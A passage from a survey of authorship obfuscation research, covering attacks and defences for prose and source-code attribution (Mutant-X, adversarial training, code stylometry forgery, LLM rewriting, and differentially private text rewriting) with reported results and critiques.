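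Mutant-X's edits help explain this. They mostly raised the number of words that occur only once and shifted the frequencies of letter combinations such as "ent" and "ver". They hardly changed the punctuation or the share of words like "the" and "in". The search had found the few measurements that could change this one random forest's decision and left the author's other habits alone.

A second weakness was that the wrong author to whom a disguised text is attributed can give away the real one. In the test with five essayists, every disguised text attributed to author 1 was by author 3, and every one attributed to author 3 was by author 1. Mahmood and colleagues thought it a strong assumption that an opponent would know this pattern, but anyone with a copy of Mutant-X and some writing by each candidate could work it out. The attributors of 2022 were trained using much the same material.

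### Words that a language model would not expect

In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) moved from obfuscation to detection and asked whether an analyst could tell that a program had altered a text. They measured how predictable each word was, whereas the 2012 detector of human disguise had counted features of style.

A language model assigns a probability to every word given the words around it. Mutant-X picks replacements close in meaning to the original words, without checking whether they suit the rest of the sentence. After "online reputation management", for example, a reader might expect "toolbox" but not "wrench". People write unlikely words too, so a single one doesn't show that a text was obfuscated, but an obfuscator that replaces one word in twenty in each round leaves more of them than usual.

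The detector used the language models GPT-2, which predicts a word from the words before it, and BERT, which uses the words on both sides. It sorted the probabilities of the words in a text from highest to lowest. The probabilities drop faster down this list when the text has been obfuscated. A classifier then learned to distinguish obfuscated texts from originals by their lists, in some versions by applying an image-recognition network to a plot of the probabilities. Mahmood and colleagues tried 160 combinations of language model, representation and classifier on the output of Mutant-X and two PAN programs, the averaging program and the sentence transformer of 2017. They trained on texts by five authors and tested on texts by five others, so the detector couldn't succeed by recognising individual authors.

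The best combination reached an F-measure of 0.92 on the essays and 0.77 on the blogs. On the texts that had fooled an attributor, it reached 0.95 and 0.83. The paper reports the average of these four scores, 0.87. The old detector, retrained on the same essays, scored 0.49. The successful disguises were easier to detect, which is a problem for the writer. The edits that protect a text seem to be the ones that make it read strangely.

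The 0.87 overstates the detector's performance in two ways, though. It averages the best of 160 combinations for each set of texts, and an analyst couldn't know in advance which would be best. Half of the combinations scored below about 0.72. It also combines results for three obfuscators, whose average error rates on the essays were 7% for the sentence transformer, 48% for the averaging program and 72% for Mutant-X. A typical detector thus missed most of what Mutant-X had written, and the overall score was high largely because the two older programs were easier to detect.

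The best detector also wrongly flagged about 35 of 1,900 untouched blog posts, just under 2%, so false alarms would be as much of a problem in a large archive as they were for the 2012 detector.

### Fooling ten attributors at once

Mahmood and colleagues suggested at the end of the 2019 paper that transferability might improve if Mutant-X kept editing after the attribution had changed, and if several attributors guided it instead of one. Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues tried both ideas in *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021).

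An ensemble of ten small support vector machines replaced the single attributor inside Mutant-X. Each machine used only 30 features, drawn at random from the Writeprints-Static feature set, and the ten voted on the author. The vote was very accurate, even though none of the machines was on its own.

This helps because attributors rely on different features even when given the same set. The random forest's five most important features included the letter "a", the digit 1 and the words "is" and "had". For one of the boundaries drawn by the ordinary support vector machine, the top five were "by", "and", "was", "in" and "that". A search guided by the random forest can succeed by changing how often "is" and "had" occur, without affecting a support vector machine that relies on "by" and "and". To change the result of a vote among ten attributors with different lists, the search has to shift features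 on several of the lists, which makes it more likely that an unfamiliar attributor depends on something that has changed. In geometric terms, the vote roughly averages the ten boundaries between authors, and a text that has crossed the average boundary has usually moved further than one that has just crossed a single boundary at its nearest point.

Haroon and colleagues tested the three versions of Mutant-X against eleven attributors, using essays from groups of five authors. The table gives the share of obfuscated texts that each attributor got wrong.

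| Attributor used by the analyst | Guided by a support vector machine | Guided by a random forest | Guided by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 93.7% | 26.2% | 61.0% |
| Random forest | 1.6% | 28.2% | 18.4% |
| Logistic regression | 1.6% | 5.8% | 15.8% |
| Ensemble | 7.4% | 29.1% | 71.9% |
| Average of four attributors with other features | 11.9% | 24.3% | 33.5% |
| Average of all eleven | 18.3% | 21.7% | 38.0% |

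In the last row, the ensemble was 1.7 times as effective as the random forest and 2.1 times as effective as the single support vector machine. These averages include cases where the analyst's attributor is of the same kind as the one that guided the search. The four attributors with other features are closer to what a writer would face, and against them the ensemble was 1.4 times as effective as the random forest. That is still an improvement, but about two thirds of the texts were attributed to the right author, and against logistic regression 84% were.

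Training a random forest involves chance, so two forests trained on the same texts differ slightly. Haroon and colleagues trained several forests and found that texts written to fool one of them fooled the others only 28% of the time. An analyst can therefore undo much of Mutant-X's effect by training the same attributor again, even without knowing that anyone has used Mutant-X.

The researchers expected an ensemble whose members often disagreed to work best, but it worked worst. Disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence in every author, including the right one, and Mutant-X uses that confidence to decide which edits to keep. The researchers suspected that this problem is specific to Mutant-X.

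The ensemble version, which gave more protection, also preserved less of the original meaning. Its average METEOR score was 0.36, compared with 0.42 for the version guided by a random forest. The PAN programs had scored between 0.36 and 0.46 on five-author essays in 2019, so the ensemble version had lost the advantage in preserving meaning that Mutant-X was supposed to have.

Haroon and colleagues also argued that drawing the 30 features at random would protect against an analyst who trains on the program's output, because the analyst can't predict which features the ensemble uses. They didn't test this, and it may not hold, because an analyst could run the program many times with different random draws and train on all the results.

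### Training on the disguise

Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, did train on Mutant-X's output, although they used the original version with its single random forest. This is called adversarial training, and others had already applied it to attributors of source code. The analyst runs the obfuscator on each candidate's known writing, labels each result with its real author and trains an attributor on those texts. The attributor can learn to use any features that survive obfuscation and still distinguish the candidates.

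The experiment used 80 training posts and 20 test posts from each of 15 bloggers, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. The attributor was again a random forest with Writeprints-Static. The second obfuscator was PAN's sentence transformer from 2017, which expands or forms contractions like "don't", deletes remarks in parentheses and substitutes synonyms. Each row of the table is an attributor, and each column is a kind of test text.

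| Training texts | Untouched | Sentence transformer | Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Sentence transformer | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Mutant-X | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Both obfuscators | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Both obfuscators and untouched | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

The paper's abstract loosely summarizes this as cutting the obfuscators' effect from 20–30% to 5–10%. Against the ordinary attributor, the sentence transformer lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points and Mutant-X by 32. When the analyst knew which program had obfuscated the text and trained on its output, the drops shrank to 8 points for the sentence transformer and 1 point for Mutant-X. When the analyst knew only that it was one of the two, the drops were 13 and 8 points.

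Results for individual bloggers varied widely around these averages. In texts from the sentence transformer, every attributor identified one blogger every time, and none identified a second in more than 35% of cases. The program had protected a third blogger fairly well, but the retraining raised the identification rate from 45% to 80%.

### When the analyst guesses wrong

An analyst who wrongly thinks an untouched text has been obfuscated, and uses the attributor trained on both programs, identifies the author 68.3% of the time instead of 76.7%, a modest loss. Guessing the wrong program lowers accuracy more. The attributor trained on the sentence transformer identified 57.3% of Mutant-X's texts, compared with 75.7% for the one trained on Mutant-X and 44.3% for the one trained on no obfuscated text. The attributor trained on Mutant-X identified 48.5% of the sentence transformer's texts, slightly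 below the 50.7% for the one that had never seen obfuscated text. Zhai and colleagues write that even an analyst who guesses wrong does at least as well as one who never retrained. In this last case the analyst did slightly worse, though the difference is only six or seven texts in 300.

The attributor in the last row avoids guessing by training on everything. It may even make the detector of 2020 unnecessary for Mutant-X. Suppose an analyst relied on a detector that misses 72% of Mutant-X's texts, and ran the attributor trained on both programs only when the detector raised an alarm. The overall accuracy on those texts would be about 51%, while training on everything gives 68.8% with no detector at all. (The 72% comes from essays and the rest from blogs, so this is only a rough comparison.)

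But an attributor trained on everything scores 10 points lower on untouched texts, and most texts are untouched. Based on the figures in the table, this training helps overall only if more than about three texts in ten have been through Mutant-X, or about half have been through the sentence transformer. The loss may be smaller in practice. Zhai and colleagues kept the training set the same size throughout, so this attributor was trained on only a third as many untouched posts as the ordinary one. An analyst would have no reason to discard the rest.

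### How much of this was learning?

The recovery against Mutant-X is weaker evidence than the recovery against the sentence transformer that the attributor learned to undo obfuscation, even though the Mutant-X result looks more impressive. Mutant-X edits a text until the output of one particular attributor changes. Retraining produces a different attributor, and earlier tests had already shown that Mutant-X's edits often fail against a newly trained random forest with no obfuscated texts in its training data.

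The table supports this suspicion. The attributor trained only on the sentence transformer's output, with no texts from Mutant-X, scored 57.3% on both Mutant-X's texts and untouched ones, so Mutant-X gave no protection against it. Every retrained attributor in the table did at least as well on Mutant-X's texts as on the originals. Zhai and colleagues don't report results for a second random forest trained on untouched posts with a different random start, which would settle the matter. If it had also scored well above 44.3%, much of the gain would have come from retraining of any kind.

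The sentence transformer is a cleaner test because it queries no attributor, so its changes aren't aimed at a particular one. Training on its output raised accuracy from 50.7% to 68.6%, while training on Mutant-X's output didn't help. Here the attributor does seem to have learned how the program changes a text. Some of the loss in accuracy remained, probably because the program deletes words and changes more of the text, which removes habits the attributor could have learned from.

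### Four moves

| Move | Who adapted | What stayed fixed | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant-X (2019) | The obfuscator, by querying one attributor | The attributors | The obfuscator against that attributor; the attributors in nearly every other case |
| Detection by word predictability (2020) | The detector, by training on obfuscated texts | Mutant-X and two PAN programs | The detector against the PAN programs; Mutant-X usually escaped |
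| Mutant-X guided by an ensemble (2021) | The obfuscator, by fooling ten attributors at once | Eleven attributors trained on ordinary writing | The obfuscator gained ground, but most texts still went to the right author |
| Adversarial training (2022) | The attributor, by training on obfuscated texts | The 2019 Mutant-X and one PAN program | The attributor |

In every row, the side that adapted did better than it had before, and the other side had no chance to respond. The rows aren't equally realistic. In the 2022 experiment the analyst adapted last, as usually happens outside the laboratory. The analyst also had another advantage, because Mutant-X prepared the training and test texts in the same way. A real analyst would have to guess which program the writer used and with what settings.

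The series also never tested the improved obfuscator against the improved attributor. Zhai and colleagues didn't try the 2021 ensemble version, whose wider changes might have worked better against the retrained attributor than the original's did.

### An obfuscator that answers back

A writer could adapt Mutant-X to counter the retrained attributor without much redesign. Like the analyst, the writer would first run Mutant-X on other people's texts and train attributors on the output. Several of these attributors, trained with different random starts, would then replace the ensemble that guides the search. Adding a language model's probabilities to the score would discourage substitutions like "wrench" and make detection harder. The analyst could then train on the new program's output, and so on. None of the four papers tried even the first step, so there is no evidence about whether repeated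 rounds would end with one side prevailing or with the text losing its meaning.

Gröndahl and Asokan used adversarial training before Zhai and colleagues did. It defeated ParChoice and three neural rewriting programs, but it failed when ParChoice chose among its paraphrases at random, presumably because random choices leave no consistent pattern to learn. The random version, however, gave little protection even against ordinary classifiers. In two-way tests, such as telling Trump's sentences from Obama's, it lowered their accuracy by 1 to 12 percentage points, while versions that chose paraphrases to mislead a classifier often lowered it by 20 to 40.

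Rewriting a whole text may resist retrained attributors better than replacing words. In *TAROT*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2024) repeated the retraining attack on newer obfuscators, using film reviews by ten people. Attributors trained on the output recovered much of their accuracy against two programs that substitute words or short phrases, but programs that used a language model to rewrite the whole review mostly remained effective. The most protective of these cut an ordinary attributor's accuracy from 99.8% to 34.7%, though it was one of two that became less effective when the attributor trained on a mixture of original and rewritten reviews. Loiseau and colleagues had trained it to move texts away from their authors in a fixed neural representation of style, and didn't retrain it against the attributors that had adapted to it.

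## Disguising the authorship of source code (2015 to 2026)

Rewritten source code is easier to check than rewritten prose because a computer can run it. If the original and rewritten programs give the same output on a good set of test cases, the rewrite has probably preserved what the program does. Obfuscators of prose have no reliable way to check that a text still means the same, so a person has to read the result.

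Programming languages offer many near-exact equivalents, such as two kinds of loop or two commands for printing a number, while English synonyms rarely fit every sentence. Tests can check whether a rewritten program still works, but only on the inputs that somebody thought to try, and a program can pass them all and still be unreadable.

Some programmers have strong reasons to hide their identity. The creator of Bitcoin released it under a pseudonym, and an Iranian court sentenced a programmer to death over photo-sharing software that other people used for pornography. Malware writers and students who hand in someone else's work also want to hide who wrote the code.

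### Identifying 250 programmers

Most later attacks targeted the attributor that Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) described in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*. The paper used entries to Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone writes programs to solve the same problems. Its main test covered 250 entrants from 2014 who had each solved the same nine problems in C++, with about 70 lines per solution. The attributor was trained on eight problems and tested on the ninth, with each problem held out in turn, so it couldn't identify anyone by topic.

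It used three kinds of feature. Layout features include tabs, spaces and blank lines. Lexical features count the words in the code, such as variable names and commands. Syntactic features describe how the parts of the program fit together. This gave about 120,000 features, and the researchers kept those with some information gain, which is

H(A) − H(A|M)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the author and H(A|M) is the uncertainty that remains once the value of feature M is known. With four equally likely authors, for example, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If two of them always write "while" loops and the other two never do, checking for "while" leaves 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit. Only 928 features passed, of which 55% were lexical, 44% syntactic and 1% layout.

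A random forest of 300 decision trees then identified the author correctly 95% of the time, compared with 0.4% for guessing. Choosing features on the test data can inflate accuracy, but the features chosen on the 2014 entries did even better (97%) on 250 entrants from 2012.

Accuracy rose to 98% when the 250 people had solved different problems, probably because the problems then helped to tell the programmers apart. With 1,600 programmers, accuracy was 92.8% according to the body of the paper and 94% according to the abstract. That test also mixed problems from different years, so it isn't directly comparable with the 95%.

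Contest code is also easier to attribute because entrants work alone and in a hurry, with no style guide, and some paste their own shortcuts into every solution. As with prose, accuracy would probably be lower if the known samples came from a contest and the disputed program came from a company's shared codebase.

### A three-line program as a tree

These three lines of C++ add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

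```
int total = 0;
for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++)
    total += i;
```

Before a computer can run them, other software works out their structure, known as a syntax tree. In simplified form, with each part indented under the part it belongs to, the tree is:

```
program
    declaration: total = 0
    for
        declaration: i = 1
        condition: i <= n
        step: i++
        assignment: total += i
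```

The attributor counts the types of node, how deep they sit, and which pairs are connected, such as "for" with "declaration". Putting the whole program on one line or replacing tabs with spaces doesn't affect any of these counts, because the tree leaves out spacing. Renaming "total" to "sum" changes a label but not the shape. To change the shape, the programmer has to write the loop differently:

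```
int total = 0, i = 1;
while (i <= n)
    total += i++;
```

The result is the same, but the "for" node and its four branches are gone.

Layout is much easier to disguise. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) trained an attribution model on layout alone. It identified 27.5% of 204 programmers, but only 4.5% after a standard formatting tool had reformatted the code. In a 62-person test by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, syntactic features alone attributed 96% of the programs correctly, compared with 98% for all the features together.

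The name "syntactic" is slightly misleading, however. The attributor found about 45,000 different pairs of connected nodes, but the 58 node types can form only 58 × 58 = 3,364 ordered pairs. Most of the pairs must therefore include words from the code, such as variable names, which are easy to change.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also tried two programs that scramble code to make it hard to understand. Stunnix replaces names and strips out comments and spaces, but accuracy among 20 programmers stayed at about 99%. Tigress converts functions into a private code that a built-in interpreter runs. It cut accuracy from 96% to 67%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing, but its output ran nine times slower and would have been impossible to maintain. The researchers seem to have scrambled both the training and test files, so an attributor trained only on ordinary code might have done worse.

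### Forgery by hand

Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018), in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, asked 28 programmers to fool the 2015 attributor. Each participant studied solutions by two Code Jam entrants and then edited a program by one of them to look like the other's work. The researchers had standardised most of the layout so that participants wouldn't spend time on spacing. They tested the edited programs with 5, 20 and 50 candidate authors.

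On their first attempt, without feedback, participants got the attributor to name the person they were imitating 61% of the time and someone other than the original author 73% of the time. After they could check their forgeries against the attributor and revise them, these figures rose to 70% and 80%. The percentages fit a total of 30 forgeries better than the 27 the paper counts, but the sample is small either way.

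The disguised program solved the same problem as the original, so a change of topic can't explain the attributor's mistakes, whereas it could in the early experiments on prose.

The edits were mostly simple. Nearly everyone renamed variables, and most copied whole lines from the target's other programs, loaded the same libraries or moved declarations. Hardly anyone changed how the program solved the problem. An attributor that relied more on the method might therefore have been harder to fool, although contest problems can often be solved in only a few ways.

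Another 21 programmers judged the authorship of genuine and forged programs. Before they knew that there were any forgeries, 57% of the forgeries fooled them. After a warning, only 24% did, but their accuracy on genuine programs fell from 93% to 76% because they had become suspicious of every inconsistency. After the warning they could also answer "forgery", which meant that two of the three possible answers counted as correct for a forged program. Random guessing would have missed half of the forgeries before the warning and a third after it, so the extra answer may explain part of the improvement.

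### A search through equivalent programs

Quiring and colleagues automated the forgery by writing 36 tools, each of which makes one kind of change that should not affect the program's behavior.

| Type of change | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 14 | Replace a C++ text string with an array of characters |
| Library commands | 9 | Print with "printf" instead of "cout" |
| Control flow | 5 | Turn a "for" loop into a "while" loop |
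| Names and patterns from a template | 4 | Use the target's favorite variable names |
| Other | 4 | Add or remove optional curly braces |

The hard part is choosing which changes to make. One change can alter many features at once, and it often doesn't move the attributor's score until it is combined with others. A search that only accepts immediate improvements therefore gets stuck. The researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, a method made famous by the Go program AlphaGo:

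1. Start a tree of possible versions with the original program at its root.
2. Pick a version that has scored well so far or that the search has hardly explored.
3. Try several random sequences of up to five changes on it, and submit each result to the attributor.
4. Add the new versions to the tree and pass their scores back to every version they came from.
5. After a set number of rounds, adopt the first change that has led to the best average score, and search again from there.
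6. Stop when the attributor gives the wrong name, or the target's name if the aim is to frame somebody.

Like Mutant-X, the search needs the attributor's scores but no knowledge of how the attributor works. Quiring and colleagues tested it on code by 204 Code Jam entrants, against the random forest of 2015 and a neural network from 2018 that uses only lexical features. They tidied the code first and made no layout changes.

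| | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| Success at evasion | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Success at framing, with two samples of the target's code | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Success at framing, without samples | 71.2% | 69.1% |

Evasion reduced both attributors' accuracy to about 1%. The framing tests took 20 of the programmers and disguised each one's code as the work of each of the other 19. A later attack, *SHIELD* (2025), had similar success rates in framing programmers, from 66% to 88% depending on the attributor.

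Most evasions added, removed or changed fewer than five lines in a program of about 74 lines. Against the random forest, these edits typically altered about half the features, because one edit changes several connected counts. By contrast, Kacmarcik and Gamon's method needed dozens of separate changes per essay in the *Federalist Papers*.

Every rewritten program gave the right output on the contest's test file. But the tool that replaces a text string with an array gives the array a fixed size, such as 1,000 characters. A longer input would overrun the array, a well-known security flaw that the test file never triggered. The changes were fairly hard to spot. Fifteen people with training in computer science, told that three of six programs had been altered, classified 60% of the programs correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

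The researchers tested whether the attack works without access to the real attributor by training two random forests on different programs by the same people and letting the search query only one. Of the programs that framed the target on that forest, 79% also did so on the other, and the overall success rate was 52%. Mutant-X's disguises rarely transferred so well. But both forests used the same features and the same list of candidates, so the test is weak evidence of how the attack would fare against an unfamiliar kind of attributor. Neither attributor in the study was trained on disguised programs.

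### Training on restyled programs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave attributors that chance in *RoPGen*, starting with a faster attack of their own. The attack compares a program with the target author's code on 23 points of style, such as naming conventions and types of loop, and changes whatever differs. To evade attribution, it imitates the candidate author whose style should be most likely to mislead the attributor, judged by how many lines would have to change. It never queries the attributor and takes about 1.5 seconds per program, compared with 40 minutes for the tree search.

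RoPGen then uses both attacks as training material, an approach similar to the adversarial training that Zhai and colleagues applied to blog posts. It has three parts:

- It rewrites each training program in the style of other candidates but keeps the real author's name on it.
- It makes lightly altered copies of the training programs, using sequences of changes that had fooled the attributor before.
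- It trains the full neural network on the originals and imitations, and trains smaller parts of the same network on the lightly altered copies. Each part must identify the author by itself, which discourages the network from relying on a few features.

The training minimises the sum of the errors made by the full network and its parts. Li and colleagues applied it to the neural network that Quiring and colleagues had attacked and to another that reads paths through the syntax tree. The table gives the attacks' success rates on C++ programs by 204 Code Jam entrants, before and after the new training. The tree search could make at most three changes per program.

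| Attack | Lexical network | Path network |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion by restyling | 94.8% → 15.0% | 95.0% → 35.0% |
| Evasion by tree search | 87.7% → 58.3% | 81.3% → 60.0% |
| Framing by restyling | 43.9% → 3.4% | 36.8% → 6.3% |
| Framing by tree search | 22.2% → 19.4% | 9.7% → 5.1% |

Across all four collections of programs, the training lowered the success rate of evasion by an average of 41 percentage points and that of framing by 23. The success rate of evasion fell by an average of 50 points for restyling but only 22 for tree search. When the search could make five changes instead of three, it still evaded the retrained lexical network 67% of the time, and its success rate at framing barely changed (38.8% before the training, 37.7% after).

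After the training, the lexical network's accuracy on untouched programs in this collection rose from 88% to 92%. Judging by the combined figures, it would identify roughly 78% of restyled programs, up from 5%, and 38% of those altered by the tree search, up from 11%. The path network also gained protection, but its accuracy on untouched programs fell from 85% to 68%. Its training took 98 minutes instead of one, though attributing a program took about as long as before.

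As with prose, training on one disguise didn't help against another. When the researchers trained the lexical network only on programs from the tree search, restyled programs evaded it every time. Adding restyled programs to the training set cut the evasion rate to 16%, close to RoPGen's 15%, so on this collection most of the gain came from the extra programs and little from training parts of the network separately. On C programs from the code-sharing site GitHub, RoPGen's other steps made more difference, cutting evasion by restyling from 28% to 12%.

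Li and colleagues don't make clear whether they reran the tree search against the retrained networks. If they reused programs tailored to the old ones, a new search might succeed more often than the table suggests. The restyling attack couldn't adapt to the retrained networks because it doesn't query the attributor. It also changed the same 23 style attributes used to train RoPGen, so someone who rewrote a program in other ways might still avoid identification.

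### Language models on both sides

Language models trained on code have since made attributors harder to fool. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) adapted seven such models to attribution, using 12,000 pieces of code by 463 programmers. Some of the code came from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises where anyone can submit a rewritten program to see whether it still passes. Rule-based rewrites fooled the older path network 42% of the time. They fooled six of the seven language models less often. The exception was Code Llama, the largest, which the researchers had only partly retrained.

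The reason seems to be that the smaller models drew on many kinds of evidence, so a rewrite that changed the names or the loops left much of it intact. Two models had also learned in earlier training to treat a program and a renamed or reordered copy as equivalent. They resisted those particular changes much better than the models they were built from.

A language model can also disguise code, without relying on a fixed list of changes. In *Attributing ChatGPT-Transformed Synthetic Code*, Choi, Alkinoon and colleagues had ChatGPT (running GPT-4) rewrite programs written by people and by ChatGPT itself. The rewrites misled an existing attribution system, but they fell into at most 12 styles, some much more common than others. A new system trained on these styles reached up to 87.5% accuracy, and a simpler classifier could distinguish ChatGPT's code from human code up to 93% of the time.

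These results concern ChatGPT's style, not that of the person whose program it rewrote. An analyst might learn that a model had rewritten the code, and even which model, without learning who wrote the original. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) describes a classifier that attributes C programs to the language models that generated them.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) checked whether the rewritten code still worked. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were several generations old by then. They gave each model ten samples of Java code and four kinds of instruction: change the style, adopt a named programmer's or region's style, copy an example, or translate the code into C++ and back. They gave each instruction both as a single request and as a series of steps.

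Only 40 of the 160 rewrites evaded a random forest classifier that was 95% accurate on ordinary code. Step-by-step instructions succeeded about twice as often as single requests (27 successes against 13). The choice of code sample mattered at least as much, since one of the ten samples accounted for 12 of the 40 successes and another never evaded the classifier. The labels were software projects rather than people, and code from one project shares names and subject matter that a change of style may leave unchanged.

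Pordanesh and Tan were able to test 80 of the rewrites in the projects the code came from. Of these, 46 passed all their tests, 33 failed to compile and one compiled but failed a test. Only eight both worked and evaded the attributor. Many rewrites failed because they renamed a class or function that the rest of the project relied on. A programmer can rename almost anything in a contest entry, but many names in a larger project have to stay, which removes one of the easiest disguises.

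The compilation failures are weak evidence about current models, which can compile a program, read the error messages and fix the mistakes. The low evasion rate may also be out of date. The attributor in this study was not adapted to the model's rewrites, and adversarial training on them might help it. Choi and colleagues grouped their training programs by ChatGPT's styles, not by original author, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the original programmer's style survives.

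## Rewriting with a mathematical privacy guarantee (2018 to 2026)

Many of the obfuscators tested so far became less effective once an attributor had trained on their output. Tests can only cover existing attributors, so some researchers have looked for a proof instead. They build randomness into the rewriting and calculate how much the result could reveal to an attributor using any method.

The calculation rests on differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database. An older survey technique shows the idea. People who are asked whether they have ever shoplifted secretly flip a coin. If it lands heads, they tell the truth, and if it lands tails, they flip again and let the second flip decide whether they answer yes or no. A shoplifter says yes with probability 0.75 and anyone else with probability 0.25, so a yes can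 only triple the odds that the person has shoplifted.

### A ceiling for every attributor

A rewriting program is differentially private with a budget of ε (epsilon) if, for any two original texts x and y and any rewritten text z,

Pr(x becomes z) ≤ e^ε · Pr(y becomes z).

In the survey, the largest factor is 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy, and when ε is zero the output doesn't depend on the original.

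Suppose k people are equally likely to have written the original, and an attributor sees only z. Let p₁ be the probability that the program would produce z from the first person's text, p₂ the same for the second person, and so on. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first person is the author is p₁ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ). The definition makes each of the other k − 1 terms at least p₁/e^ε, so this probability can't exceed

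e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1).

| Budget ε | Highest possible accuracy with 100 candidates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 16.9% |
| 5 | 60.0% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

The derivation doesn't depend on how the attributor works, so the ceiling also covers attributors trained on the program's output and ones not yet invented. Wang notes that this line of work assumes an opponent who knows everything about the candidates except which of them wrote the text. Evidence from elsewhere can still narrow the list of candidates, though. If only two of the hundred people had access to a leaked file, k is 2 and the ceiling at ε = 1 is 73%. The ceiling also doesn't predict how accurate an attributor will be. At ε = 10 an attributor may still do badly, but the proof no longer rules out that it does well.

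When a program rewrites several texts by one person independently, their budgets add. The probability of a pair of outputs is the product of the two probabilities, so the factors multiply and the exponents add. Ten texts with a budget of 1 each have a total budget of 10, which raises the ceiling from 2.7% to 99.6%. Budgets also add within a text when a program treats each word separately, so 200 words at 0.05 each also have a total budget of 10.

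### The ceiling applies to readers too

The definition covers any two texts, even on different subjects. A complaint about a manager and a recipe for soup must be almost equally likely to produce any given output. The derivation therefore also works when the k possibilities are messages instead of authors. If a writer could have sent any of 100 equally likely messages, a reader who sees the text rewritten at ε = 1 can pick the right one at most 2.7% of the time.

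In practice the writer is worse off, because there are far more possible messages than suspects. With a million possible messages, the budget must be at least 13.8 for a reader to have an even chance of recovering the right one. At that budget, the guarantee only limits an attributor with 100 suspects to 99.99% accuracy. A program that provably hides the author in this sense must also hide nearly everything the author wanted to communicate.

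A weaker definition could require only that texts with the same meaning be hard to tell apart, but researchers would then have to define "the same meaning" mathematically. Most have instead kept something close to the strict definition and accepted very large privacy budgets.

### Noise on word counts

Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2018), in *SynTF*, gave up on readable text. They had in mind a company that wants an outside analyst to sort its customers' emails by topic without learning who wrote them. Their program gives the analyst a list of word counts:

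1. Drop common words such as "the", reduce the rest to their dictionary forms, and count them.
2. Draw one of these words at random, with frequent words more likely.
3. Replace it with a word from the whole vocabulary, chosen with probability proportional to e^(ε·s/2), where s is a similarity score between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 150 words, and count the results.

Step 3 uses the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy. Similar words are much more likely to be chosen than dissimilar ones, but every word has some chance. The similarity score also penalizes words that share pairs of letters with the original, so the program favors synonyms with a different spelling, which changes the character n-grams.

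On newsgroup posts by ten people, SynTF lowered the attributor's F-measure from 0.64 to 0.42, while the F-measure of a classifier that sorted posts by newsgroup fell only from 0.69 to 0.60. A program that only deleted names and other personal details lowered the attributor's F-measure to 0.57. Some of SynTF's advantage came from step 1, which discards function words and word order without any randomness.

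The best setting had an ε of 47.5 per word. Weggenmann and Kerschbaum calculated that the true privacy loss was lower, about 25.4 per word, but that still adds up to 3,810 over 150 words, at which point the ceiling is effectively 100%. They also showed why the budget has to be large. If a vocabulary of 30,000 words contains ten acceptable substitutes for each word, the program needs an ε of at least 2 · ln(29,990/10), or about 16, per word to choose one of the ten at least half of the time. Even if the true loss were half of that, a 150-word text would need a budget of 1,200.

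### Noise on each word

Other programs replace the words of a sentence in place. The best-known version, from 2020, takes each word's embedding (a list of numbers, as in Mutant-X), adds random noise and substitutes a word whose embedding is close to the result. It relies on a looser definition called metric differential privacy, which replaces e^ε with e^(ε·d), where d is the distance between the two original texts. The program therefore has to make "happy" hard to distinguish from "glad" but not from "Tuesday".

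Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022) argued in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* that such guarantees are much weaker than they seem. The output always has as many words as the input, so a text of nine words and a text of twelve cannot produce the same output. This violates the strict definition, and designers get around it by limiting the guarantee to texts of equal length. The privacy budget also grows with every word. The metric version obscures this growth because d is a sum over all the words, so the total ε·d for a long text can be huge even when designers quote a small ε.

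They also object that the rewriting preserves word order and sentence length, since earlier research had identified authors from syntax alone. Someone who always puts "today" at the start of a sentence will still have its replacement there. The rewriting also damages grammar. With an ε of 8, it changed about one word in six to a different part of speech, such as a noun to a verb.

Mattern and colleagues then tested the method on film reviews by ten people. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Sentiment means whether a review is favorable, which a classifier should still detect after rewriting.

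| Reviews | Author, attributor trained on originals | Author, attributor trained on rewritten texts | Sentiment, classifier trained on rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Word noise, ε = 10 per word | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Word noise, ε = 6 per word | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

At ε = 10, rewriting hides authorship well from an attribution model that hasn't been retrained, but retraining removes most of that protection. Stronger noise protects better against retraining, but it destroys most of the text's sentiment and still leaves attribution far more accurate than guessing.

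### Noise on a whole sentence

Weggenmann and colleagues used a different method in 2022. One neural network compresses a sentence into a list of numbers, the program limits their size and adds noise, and a second network writes a new sentence from the noisy list. Because the noise applies to the whole sentence, the new sentence can differ from the original in length and word order.

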